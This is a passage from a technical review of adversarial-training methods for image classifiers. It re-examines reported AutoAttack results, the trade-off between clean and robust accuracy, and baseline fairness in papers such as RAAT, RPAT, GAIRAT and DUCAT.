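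Adversarial training can produce a milder version of the problem by making the logits very large or very small. If they are very large, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, which AutoAttack's DLR loss avoids. Very small logits make the class probabilities nearly equal. Because the gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, PGD then pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, although it needs to reach only one.

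Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, its nearest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0.3 each. The nearest rival then gets only 17% of the gradient's weight on wrong classes. Multiplying all of the model's logits by ten would not change its answer to any image, but it would raise the rival's share to 95%, so PGD would target the rival much more effectively.

A model can also overfit to the attack used in its training, as the early trial version of DUCAT did. The finished method may have the same problem to a small degree. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, adding DUCAT to PGD-AT raises accuracy by 3.9 points under PGD-10, 0.9 under PGD-100 and 0.2 under AutoAttack.

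### MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL under AutoAttack

The methods that treat images near the decision boundary differently looked at least as robust as PGD-AT in their original tests. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, GAIRAT beat PGD-AT by almost six points under PGD-20, and MMA with a ceiling of 20 did slightly better than PGD-AT in the PGD tests in its own paper. But the RPAT and RAAT papers list AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 of only 37.2% for MMA, 37.7% for GAIRAT and 39.6% for MAIL, all with PreActResNet-18.

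The original tests used wider networks, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) trained all three methods alongside PGD-AT and obtained the same AutoAttack figures that the later papers list. The table gives their averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Network | Measure | PGD-AT | MMA | GAIRAT | MAIL |
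|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | Clean | 81.6% | 85.5% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.0% | 37.2% | 37.7% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | Clean | 85.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 51.9% | 43.1% | 41.8% | 43.3% |
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | Clean | 89.8% | 93.9% | 89.9% | 89.4% |
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 45.6% | 41.0% | 37.6% | 41.2% |
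| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | Clean | 53.0% | 60.6% | 52.0% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 23.7% | 18.4% | 19.8% | 16.7% |

MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL all score below PGD-AT under AutoAttack in every setting, by 3.9 to 10.8 points. MMA's clean accuracy is 2.2 to 7.6 points higher than PGD-AT's, but GAIRAT and MAIL have lower clean accuracy than PGD-AT in almost every setting.

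Kanai and colleagues also ran PGD-20 and the separate parts of AutoAttack on their CIFAR-10 models. Nearly all the methods that favour "important" images (they include MART in this group) beat PGD-AT under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack's improved version of PGD. But all of them did worse than PGD-AT when measured by the worst result over all the attacks. Since these comparisons used the same kind of model, the choice of network doesn't explain the gap.

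### Why the reweighted models looked robust

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) traced GAIRAT's apparent robustness to the scale of its logits. The published GAIRAT model had 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it had learned from extra images, so they retrained the method on CIFAR-10 alone. When they corrected PGD-20 for logit scale, the retrained model's accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89%.

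The same correction weakened the attack on PGD-AT, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. No single scale gives the strongest attack on every model, so a fair comparison uses the lower accuracy for each. GAIRAT then goes from 7.0 points above PGD-AT to 2.8 points below it. Running PGD for 200 small steps without the correction hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack alone would not have exposed the problem.

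Hitaj and colleagues think the correction works by strengthening the gradient. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size should not matter unless it is so small that it rounds to zero. GAIRAT was most vulnerable when Hitaj and colleagues enlarged the logits, which suggests that its outputs were too flat and that plain PGD was pushing toward too many wrong classes at once.

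The GAIRAT paper argues that nobody can expect a defence trained on one attack to stop every other. This argument is weak because the budget defines what the attacker may do, so any attack within it is allowed. PGD-AT also trains on PGD, yet the original model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points under AutoAttack.

Kanai and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They measured how far the logit of the true class leads the highest wrong logit. An image is certain to withstand the attack if

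$$z_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x) \;\ge\; (L_{\max} + L_y)\,\epsilon,$$

where $L_y$ is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can change the true logit, and $L_{\max}$ is the highest such rate for any class. A lead of 3 is enough if the two rates allow a combined change of 2 within the budget, but not if they allow 4.

After PGD-AT, attacked training images fell into two groups, one with large leads and one with leads near zero. After GAIRAT, MAIL, MMA or MART, the leads formed a single sharp peak near zero. So these methods had not raised the leads on hard images, and had lowered them on easy ones. The drop on easy images makes sense for GAIRAT, which gives almost no weight to images that already resist the attack, so little in its loss keeps their leads large.

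A small lead alone doesn't show that a model is vulnerable, because shrinking all the logits shrinks the leads without changing any answer. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared the leads with the rates of change, which they estimated from the gradient at each image. Most of the reweighting methods left a larger share of images below the safe level than PGD-AT did. These shares are only estimates, because the gradient at one point can miss a steeper slope nearby. However, methods with a large share of test images below the safe level also had low AutoAttack accuracy.

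Giving hard images special treatment can still work. Kanai and colleagues' own method, SOVR, keeps cross-entropy for most images and switches to a different loss for those with the smallest leads:

$$-z_y + \sum_k \log\big(1 + e^{z_k}\big).$$

This loss pushes the true logit up and each wrong logit down separately. When it was applied to 40% of each batch on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.0% to 49.4% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 81.9%. The results are evidence against multiplying cross-entropy by a weight, but much weaker evidence against the idea that images near the decision boundary matter.

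### RAAT's lead over Consistency-AT

RAAT does score higher than PGD-AT under AutoAttack, but it should also be compared with Consistency-AT, an older method with a similar penalty. Wang and colleagues tested RAAT and Consistency-AT with PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimizes the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy. The table shows RAAT's lead over Consistency-AT in percentage points.

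| Dataset | Network | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 1.70 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2.51 | 3.23 | 1.73 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.63 | 0.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

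On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of RAAT's lead over Consistency-AT disappears under AutoAttack. RAAT's accuracy is 5.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, compared with a 4.0-point drop for Consistency-AT. Evidently, some images that RAAT classifies correctly under PGD have harmful perturbations that PGD does not find. Over-adaptation to PGD-10 does not explain this well, because RAAT's lead grows under PGD-100 and remains when the loss is changed.

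MART shows a similar pattern in the same experiments. It beats PGD-AT by 1.8 points under PGD-10 and 2.5 under PGD-100. Its lead is only 0.2 points under Carlini-Wagner, and the two methods perform equally under AutoAttack.

This evidence does not prove that RAAT masks gradients. RAAT may move some images far enough from the decision boundary to withstand weaker attacks but not the strongest ones. That would be a real improvement, though too small to count in a worst-case test. The combined AutoAttack figure does not show which of its four attacks closed the gap. If Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled the model on many images where the gradient attacks failed, masking would be the likely reason.

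RAAT's 0.22-point lead over Consistency-AT under AutoAttack is no larger than the variation between runs. The lead also shrinks from PGD-10 to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the wider network, but it grows slightly in the other three settings. RAAT's robustness advantage on CIFAR-10 is probably much smaller than its lead under PGD, and on ResNet-18 it may be zero.

### When AutoAttack is too weak

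AutoAttack searches for a perturbation that raises any other output above that of the true class. In an ordinary classifier, this is the same as causing a mistake. DUCAT maps dummy-class predictions back to the original classes, so a perturbation can meet AutoAttack's goal without causing a mistake.

In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested DUCAT with an attack that treats a class and its dummy as the same answer. They used the ResNet-18 models from the DUCAT paper and the usual budget of 8/255. The table compares their results with the AutoAttack figures for the same models and for the base methods without DUCAT.

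| Dataset | Base method | Base alone: AutoAttack | With DUCAT: AutoAttack | With DUCAT: adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

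Under stronger attack, DUCAT's 11.9-point gain in robust accuracy over PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 becomes a 17.2-point loss. DUCAT still improves clean accuracy, but it greatly reduces robustness. A chart in the same paper shows 26.42% instead of 29.52% for this model, but the discrepancy does not affect this conclusion.

The last column comes from a different attack than the base figures, but the comparison is still reasonable because each attack's objective suits the model it was used on, and PGD-AT has no dummy classes for the adapted attack to exploit. DUCAT would be more robust than PGD-AT only if PGD-AT's true accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 were below 29.52%, and years of attacks on similar models have given no sign of that.

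Results with the Carlini-Wagner attack also support this explanation. Carlini-Wagner is usually a stronger test than PGD, and in the RAAT experiments it lowers PGD-AT's accuracy 1.8 points further than PGD-100 does. When DUCAT is added to PGD-AT, the order reverses. Yu and colleagues measured 73.03% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and 62.71% under PGD, both with 100 steps. Apparently, an attack that pursues the wrong goal more effectively sends more images into the harmless dummy class.

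DUCAT trains the model to give a clean image's dummy about a quarter of the probability, so the pairing of classes and dummies is visible in the model's ordinary outputs. Keeping the pairing secret, which Wang and colleagues assume is done, therefore offers little protection. But Yu and colleagues go too far when they describe such defences as deliberately exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation, since the DUCAT paper gives a different motive and describes the mapping openly.

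The weakness affects methods that change how a model's outputs are converted into predictions. TRADES, RPAT, RAAT and SOVR keep the ordinary output classes, so AutoAttack optimizes the right objective for them.

### What to require of a robustness figure

Readers can treat accuracy measured only with PGD as provisional, however many steps the attack takes. The minimum evidence for a gain is an AutoAttack evaluation, at the stated perturbation budget, of both the proposed model and a baseline with the same network, showing a difference clearly larger than the variation between runs. Separate results for each of AutoAttack's four attacks would help reveal gradient masking.

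AutoAttack alone is not enough to test a method that adds output classes, detects attacks, makes random choices or post-processes the network's output. Researchers should also report an attack that targets the system's final output and assumes full knowledge of the defence. Any attack can be checked by increasing the perturbation budget, which should eventually bring accuracy close to zero. The PGD attack on CA-AT did not do this at four times the usual budget.

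Finally, researchers should release their trained weights so that others can test the models that produced the published results. Yu and colleagues could do this for DUCAT, but Hitaj and colleagues had to retrain GAIRAT to test it without extra data.

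## Do the methods improve the trade-off or move along it?

Even when AutoAttack confirms a method's figures, a gain in clean accuracy may not improve the trade-off. The method may either reach a combination of clean and robust accuracy that the baseline cannot reach at any setting, or only move to a point on the baseline's own trade-off curve with more clean accuracy and less robustness. A trainer could have reached that point by changing the weight of a term in the baseline's loss. Most papers report one model per method, which is often too little to show whether the trade-off improved.

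### Why one point per method is not enough

A baseline's result at its default setting isn't enough to show whether a new method improves the trade-off. Suppose the baseline has 82% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the new method has 85% and 48%. The average of the two figures rises from 66% to 66.5%, but the methods should also be compared at the same clean accuracy, by adjusting the baseline until it reaches 85%. The new method is worse if the baseline then has 49% accuracy under AutoAttack, and two points better if it has 46%.

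On CIFAR-10, adding Wang and Liu's RPAT penalty to TRADES raised clean accuracy by 0.35 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.15. A slightly smaller $\beta$ might have done the same, since lowering it from 5 to 4 in the original TRADES sweep exchanged robustness for clean accuracy at a similar rate.

A gain on both measures is better evidence that a method improves the trade-off. If the baseline's curve slopes downwards throughout, none of its settings can beat another on both measures, so a model that beats one of those settings on both must lie off the curve. Adding RPAT to PGD-AT improves the two measures by 0.28 and 1.26 points. However, a difference in training recipe could also explain a gain on both, as could luck when the gains are this small.

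Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, define the best possible curve for a network. They consider every set of weights the network could have and plot its average clean loss against its average loss under attack. The Pareto frontier consists of the points where one loss can fall only if the other rises. To trace it, they train the network several times to lower

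$$\xi\, L_{\mathrm{adv}} + (1-\xi)\, L_{\mathrm{clean}},$$

with $\xi$ set to 0.001, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.999, and then join the points. They avoid 0 and 1 because a network trained on one loss alone may do needlessly badly on the other.

This frontier depends on the network and the data, not on the training method. Each method has its own curve on or behind the frontier, and a better method's curve is closer to it. For PGD-AT, varying the perturbation budget used in training traces the curve.

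### The mean score and NRR

Many papers combine the two accuracies into one number. With clean accuracy $C$ and AutoAttack accuracy $R$, the mean score and the Natural-Robustness Ratio (NRR) are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{C+R}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{NRR} = \frac{2CR}{C+R}.$$

The table compares five methods on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18. RPAT++ and RAAT# are versions of RPAT and RAAT built on ReBAT's code, so they also use weight averaging.

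| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Mean score | NRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | 66.70 | 62.46 |
| KD+SWA | 84.06% | 49.82% | 66.94 | 62.56 |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 66.41 | 62.70 |
| RPAT++ | 82.63% | 51.00% | 66.82 | 63.07 |
| RAAT# | 82.76% | 51.65% | 67.21 | 63.60 |

For KD+SWA, the mean is (84.06 + 49.82) / 2 = 66.94, and NRR is 2 × 84.06 × 49.82 / 133.88 = 62.56. KD+SWA has a higher mean than RPAT++ but a lower NRR. Plain weight averaging likewise has a higher mean than ReBAT but a lower NRR. RAAT# has the highest mean and NRR, but its mean is only 0.27 points above KD+SWA's, a gap about as large as the standard deviations that Wang and colleagues report for RAAT's clean and AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18.

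The order changes because the scores weight robustness differently. The mean weights clean and robust accuracy equally. A small gain in robust accuracy raises NRR $(C/R)^2$ times as much as the same gain in clean accuracy. This factor is 2.8 at $C = 83\%$ and $R = 50\%$, and 4.8 at $C = 57\%$ and $R = 26\%$, which are typical figures for CIFAR-100. Because clean accuracy is always the higher of the two here, NRR gives extra weight to robustness, although papers present it as a measure of balance. It is therefore a poor guide for someone whose main aim is to recover clean accuracy.

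Neither score shows whether a model lies off the baseline's trade-off curve. None of the other four methods beats weight-averaged PGD-AT on both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. KD+SWA gains 0.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.1 under AutoAttack. ReBAT loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.8 under AutoAttack, RPAT++ loses 0.9 and gains 1.1, and RAAT# loses 0.7 and gains 1.8. Because the comparison includes only one setting of PGD-AT, any of the four could in principle be another point on its curve.

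RPAT++ and RAAT# beat ReBAT, the method they build on, in both clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy. Compared with the figures in the ReBAT paper, RAAT# still leads on both, but RPAT++ has slightly lower AutoAttack accuracy.

### The best of two variants

Wang and colleagues also summarise RAAT's results in a table row of percentage improvements. They tested two variants: RAAT, which extends PGD-AT, and RAAT++, which extends MART. For each column, they compare the better variant with the best of four baselines (PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT).

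On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the row shows gains in every column, from 0.32% for clean accuracy to 4.60% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it combines results from two models. The clean and AutoAttack entries come from RAAT, which has 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack. The PGD and Carlini-Wagner entries come from RAAT++, which scores lower on both of those measures, at 79.70% and 47.50%. RAAT alone would still show a gain in every column, so in this case combining the models only makes some gains look larger.

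With WideResNet-28-10, combining results from two different models changes the conclusion. The clean accuracy entry comes from RAAT, which reaches 87.54% on clean data and 51.76% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack entry comes from RAAT++, which reaches 82.80% and 52.10%, respectively. TRADES reaches 51.88% under AutoAttack, so RAAT alone would show a small loss on that measure. The two best figures have a mean of 69.82, but the actual means are 69.65 for RAAT and 67.45 for RAAT++.

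The row also makes a strict comparison in one respect, because it uses the best baseline in each column, and no single baseline has all of those scores either. But the percentages are relative, so the 0.46% gain under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 is only 0.22 percentage points. At least one entry also seems to be wrong. For Tiny-ImageNet with the wider network, the row gives a 1.41% loss of clean accuracy, but the table's accuracies of 51.14% for TRADES and 49.32% for RAAT imply a 3.6% loss.

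Comparing each variant with the method it extends is more informative. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT has higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than PGD-AT. RAAT++ has 1.8 points higher clean accuracy than MART and 0.8 points higher AutoAttack accuracy. Each variant achieves both gains with a single model, although the AutoAttack gain over MART is small.

### AR-AT against a traced curve

A few papers train the same method at several settings. Waseda and colleagues provide the clearest published figures, comparing AR-AT with TRADES-AWP on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also perturbs the network's weights during training to make the loss flatter. The table shows results at different training budgets, and its last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

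| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Mean score | NRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 4/255 | 89.36% | 50.67% | 70.02 | 64.67 |
| TRADES-AWP | 5/255 | 87.76% | 52.63% | 70.20 | 65.80 |
| TRADES-AWP | 6/255 | 86.79% | 53.92% | 70.36 | 66.52 |
| TRADES-AWP | 8/255 | 84.88% | 55.35% | 70.12 | 67.01 |
| AR-AT | 8/255 | 90.81% | 51.19% | 71.00 | 65.47 |
| AR-AT | 9/255 | 89.83% | 52.60% | 71.22 | 66.35 |

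Along the TRADES-AWP curve, the mean score stays within 0.4 points, but NRR rises by 2.3 even though the method stays the same. This increase is twice the NRR gap between the best and worst of the five methods on PreActResNet-18.

AR-AT trained at 9/255 and TRADES-AWP trained at 5/255 are almost equally robust, but AR-AT has 2.1 points higher clean accuracy. This is good evidence that AR-AT improves on the TRADES-AWP trade-off curve, at least where clean accuracy is high. Comparing only NRR would miss this improvement, because TRADES-AWP at 8/255 scores higher than both AR-AT models. Someone who needs 55% accuracy under AutoAttack would still choose TRADES-AWP, because neither AR-AT model reaches that level. With stochastic weight averaging, AR-AT reaches 90.06% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy, but a fair comparison would average the TRADES-AWP weights too.

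Between neighbouring TRADES-AWP settings on the curve, accuracy under AutoAttack rises by roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Compared with weight-averaged PGD-AT on PreActResNet-18, ReBAT gains 0.6 points for each clean point lost, RPAT++ 1.3 and RAAT# 2.4. If the trade-off is similar for PGD-AT on that network, ReBAT and RPAT++ could just be moving along the PGD-AT curve, while RAAT# probably is not. On CIFAR-100, RAAT# gains 2.3 points under AutoAttack and loses only 0.3 points of clean accuracy, while RPAT++ gains 1.9 and loses 0.4. These results look even more like real improvements, although robustness may require losing less clean accuracy on that dataset.

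### Other papers that vary the balance

In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2023) plot full curves of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for TRADES and for their own method, DBAT. Like the later DUCAT, DBAT gives each class a second output for attacked images and merges the two at test time. They test it with a version of AutoAttack that takes the merging rule into account. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, raising DBAT's weight on the adversarial classes from 0.1 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 96.81% to 92.56% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 18.40% to 45.91%. Training began to diverge when the weight exceeded 10.

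TRADES could match DBAT's clean accuracy only by losing almost all its robustness. But DBAT never matched the robustness of the standard TRADES model, which has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Each method therefore reaches combinations of clean accuracy and robustness that the other does not. DBAT's robustness is also less certain. At equal weights, its accuracy falls 14.5 points, from 54.61% under PGD to 40.08% under AutoAttack, while that of TRADES falls 2.5 points. A stronger attack might therefore lower DBAT's accuracy further.

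Whether DBAT or TRADES ranks higher also depends on the score. DBAT leads by 0.710 to 0.659 on F1-robust, a combined score used by Levi and Kontorovich. On their AutoAttack figures, TRADES leads by 69.0 to 67.5 on the mean and by 65.3 to 56.4 on NRR.

Xue and colleagues trained the ordinary weighted sum at five weights and CA-AT at six target similarities. Most CA-AT points lie above the baseline's on CIFAR-10, and the advantage is smaller on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result depends on attacks that give implausible figures for CA-AT. The robust accuracy of CA-AT's two published ResNet-18 models under AutoAttack is about ten points lower than that of TRADES models with similar clean accuracy in the original $\beta$ sweep. That sweep used PGD-20, a weaker attack, but the published TRADES model lost only 3.5 points when tested with AutoAttack instead, so CA-AT probably lies below the TRADES curve.

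Two more papers report trade-off curves that favour their own methods. *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020) proposes APART, which learns how to generate the training perturbations. It trains each method at nine perturbation budgets, from 2/255 to 10/255, and the APART models give the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy. *MemLoss* (2025) proposes a loss that reuses earlier adversarial examples. It lowers $\beta$ from 4 to 1.5 in TRADES with and without this loss, and the models trained with the loss are more robust at similar clean accuracy. These are the right comparisons, but confidence in them depends on how strong the attacks were.

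*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fixes $\beta$, the weight that sets the balance in TRADES, at 1 on the grounds that PGD-AT has no such weight and tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage. This is a reasonable concern when a paper reports only the best TRADES model. But with a fixed $\beta$, the result depends on which point of the TRADES curve the researchers chose. They could instead vary both $\beta$ and the training budget of PGD-AT, so that each method has a setting to tune.

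Researchers who cannot run full trade-off curves can choose baseline settings that favour clean accuracy. In the Generalist++ paper, Wang and colleagues include TRADES with $\beta = 1$, FAT, and an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss as baselines. Levi and Kontorovich list the original Generalist at 91.03% clean accuracy and 52.91% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10. Its clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher than the TRADES-AWP model with almost the same robustness. That gap is too large to dismiss as noise, although the two figures come from different papers and training recipes.

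## How fairly method papers compare with their baselines

Researchers who propose a training method either train the baselines themselves or copy their results from other papers. They naturally put more work into their own method, and most of the disputed gains are small enough that an ordinary choice about a baseline could produce them. The RAAT and RPAT papers are good to audit because they share a lead author, a code base and a set of baselines, and both describe their settings in detail.

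### What the two papers do well

For their main tables, the RPAT and RAAT groups both started from the Consistency-AT code and used it to retrain PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT. They follow the recipe of Pang and colleagues, including its weight decay of 0.0005, and train every method for 110 epochs. Both groups report averages over three runs and have released their code. Wang and colleagues also report the spread between runs for RAAT and its baselines. Each group kept its own method's settings the same across datasets. Both methods use a penalty weight of 1, with RPAT using the midpoint of the perturbation and RAAT using one tenth of the budget for boundary samples.

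Neither group used AutoAttack to choose checkpoints. Wang and Liu kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy. Wang and colleagues used PGD-10 accuracy, which may favour a checkpoint that has adapted to that attack, since they also trained with it. Neither paper mentions a validation set, so both groups may have chosen checkpoints on the test images. Rice and colleagues found that doing this adds only about 0.2 points, and here it would help every method about equally.

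Wang and Liu also give results for the last saved model, to show that RPAT does not suffer from serious robust overfitting. With RPAT added to PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy is 48.00% at the chosen checkpoint and 47.60% at the end of training. This is weak evidence, because they give no last-model results for the baselines and because training ends only ten epochs after the first drop in the learning rate, which leaves any method little time to overfit.

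To their credit, both papers also test their method on top of a strong recipe, ReBAT. The resulting versions, RPAT++ and RAAT#, train for 200 epochs. The table compares RPAT++ with ReBAT.

| Dataset and network | ReBAT: clean | RPAT++: clean | ReBAT: AutoAttack | RPAT++: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 82.09% | 82.63% | 50.72% | 51.00% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18, larger training budget late on | 77.57% | 79.25% | 50.91% | 51.25% |
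| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 56.13% | 56.84% | 27.60% | 27.68% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.25% | 86.76% | 54.78% | 54.97% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 with CutMix | 86.66% | 87.57% | 55.64% | 55.79% |

The AutoAttack gains are tiny, and without spreads no single row is strong evidence. But RPAT++ leads on both measures in all five rows and in two further comparisons under the $\ell_2$ norm. If the penalty did nothing, some of those 14 differences should have been negative. They are not fully independent, since each model contributes two, and the ReBAT paper lists a slightly higher AutoAttack figure for PreActResNet-18 than RPAT++ reaches. Still, the results are decent evidence that RPAT adds between half a point and 1.7 points of clean accuracy to an already good recipe. They are more convincing than the 0.28-point gain over plain PGD-AT on ResNet-18.

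On CIFAR-10, RAAT# exceeds the same ReBAT figures by 0.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the gains are 0.8 and 0.5 points, respectively.

### One set of baseline runs behind three papers

The RAAT, RPAT and DUCAT papers list the same clean and AutoAttack accuracies, to the second decimal, for all four baselines on ResNet-18 across all three datasets, 24 figures in total. Separately trained networks would not agree so closely, so the three papers evidently use one set of baseline runs.

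Reusing runs is acceptable and saves a lot of computing, but none of the three papers mentions the overlap, and their descriptions of the runs differ. The number of training epochs is 130 in the DUCAT paper and 110 in the other two. The criterion for selecting checkpoints is PGD-20 in the RPAT paper and PGD-10 in the other two. All three descriptions could be true if the same checkpoint was best in every case, which is possible because the most robust checkpoint tends to come soon after the learning rate first drops.

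Three papers that measure their gains against the same PGD-AT runs are not fully separate tests, because any error in those runs affects all three results. If the runs happened to come out 0.3 points low, the gains in all three papers are 0.3 points too high.

### Margins and run-to-run noise

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT's accuracy is 0.27 points higher than Consistency-AT's on clean images and 0.22 points higher under AutoAttack. These gaps amount to 27 and 22 images in a test set of 10,000. Wang and colleagues report spreads of 0.21 to 0.27 for the four accuracy figures.

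If the spreads are standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}},$$

which for clean accuracy is $\sqrt{(0.27^2 + 0.21^2)/3} = 0.20$ points. With so few runs, the usual test (Student's t at the 5% level) requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.55 points. Two equally good methods would show a gap of 0.27 or more in about a quarter of such experiments.

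The following table shows the same calculation for the other datasets and networks. Each gap is RAAT minus Consistency-AT in percentage points, and the number in brackets is the smallest gap that would pass the test.

| Dataset | Network | Clean: gap | AutoAttack: gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | +0.27 (0.55) | +0.22 (0.53) |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | +0.64 (0.57) | +0.93 (0.71) |
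| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.00 (0.46) | +0.26 (0.64) |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | −0.95 (0.59) | +0.07 (0.55) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | +0.23 (0.31) | +0.28 (0.42) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | −0.80 (0.34) | +0.66 (0.42) |

None of the six gaps on ResNet-18 passes. On the wider network, RAAT beats Consistency-AT on both clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it is more robust but less accurate on clean images, and on CIFAR-100 it is less accurate on clean images with no clear difference in robustness. So the only evidence that RAAT improves clean accuracy over Consistency-AT is the CIFAR-10 result on the wider network, where the gap only just passes.

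RAAT's gains over PGD-AT, the plainest baseline, are better supported. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 they are 0.77 and 1.20 points, which exceed the smallest gaps that would pass, 0.57 and 0.72. RAAT is probably a real but modest improvement over PGD-AT.

Wang and Liu report no spreads for RPAT, and the DUCAT paper's main table doesn't include any either. Because the baseline runs are the same, a reader can take their spreads from the RAAT paper, but has to guess the spreads for the new methods.

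### Rivals missing from the RAAT tables

Wang and Liu added RPAT to both PGD-AT and Consistency-AT. The combination with Consistency-AT is the strongest in their ResNet-18 tables, with higher accuracy than RAAT on both measures for all three datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | RAAT | PGD-AT with RPAT | Consistency-AT with RPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 83.69% | 83.20% | 84.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 47.94% | 48.00% | 48.98% |
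| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 58.53% | 58.22% | 60.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 25.65% | 24.88% | 26.31% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Clean | 46.77% | 47.68% | 49.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack | 17.88% | 17.77% | 18.84% |

The two papers use the same network, code base, number of epochs and baseline runs, so their results are about as comparable as those of two separate papers can be. But RAAT's ResNet-18 tables all omit RPAT, even though Wang and colleagues discuss it and include it in their PreActResNet-18 comparison.

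Consistency-AT with RPAT is a more natural comparison for RAAT than PGD-AT with RPAT, because RAAT's penalty uses two attacked augmentations of each image, as Consistency-AT does. RAAT performs about as well as PGD-AT with RPAT. When comparing RAAT with methods that use extra tricks, the RAAT paper describes it as building only on plain PGD-AT, which could justify using PGD-AT with RPAT as the baseline.

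In Wang and colleagues' comparison of RAAT with nine related methods on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, RAAT has the highest mean score, 42.09. The comparison omits Consistency-AT with RPAT, which would rank above RAAT with 43.32. It also omits AR-AT, whose published clean and robust accuracies of 67.51% and 23.38% give a mean of 45.4, although RAAT would still lead on NRR by 35.7 to 34.7.

Wang and colleagues say they made this comparison on CIFAR-100 because it is closer to larger practical tasks, and they cite a concern that CIFAR-10 may not represent training with stochastic gradient descent well. The choice also happens to suit RAAT. The DUCAT paper lists CIFAR-10 results, labelled ResNet-18, for seven of the nine rivals, and four of them have a higher mean score than RAAT's 65.8: HAT (67.0), Temporal Ensembling (66.5), AWP (66.1) and ADR (66.4), a method that softens the training labels.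 RAAT would therefore have come fifth of eight. Neither this ranking nor RAAT's first place on CIFAR-100 shows whether RAAT is better or worse than its rivals, because the rivals' figures come from papers with other recipes.

The RPAT and RAAT papers also leave DUCAT out of their comparisons, although at the time it had by far the best AutoAttack figures of any method on ResNet-18. DUCAT has since lost that lead under an attack adapted to its dummy classes, so in hindsight the omission matters little.

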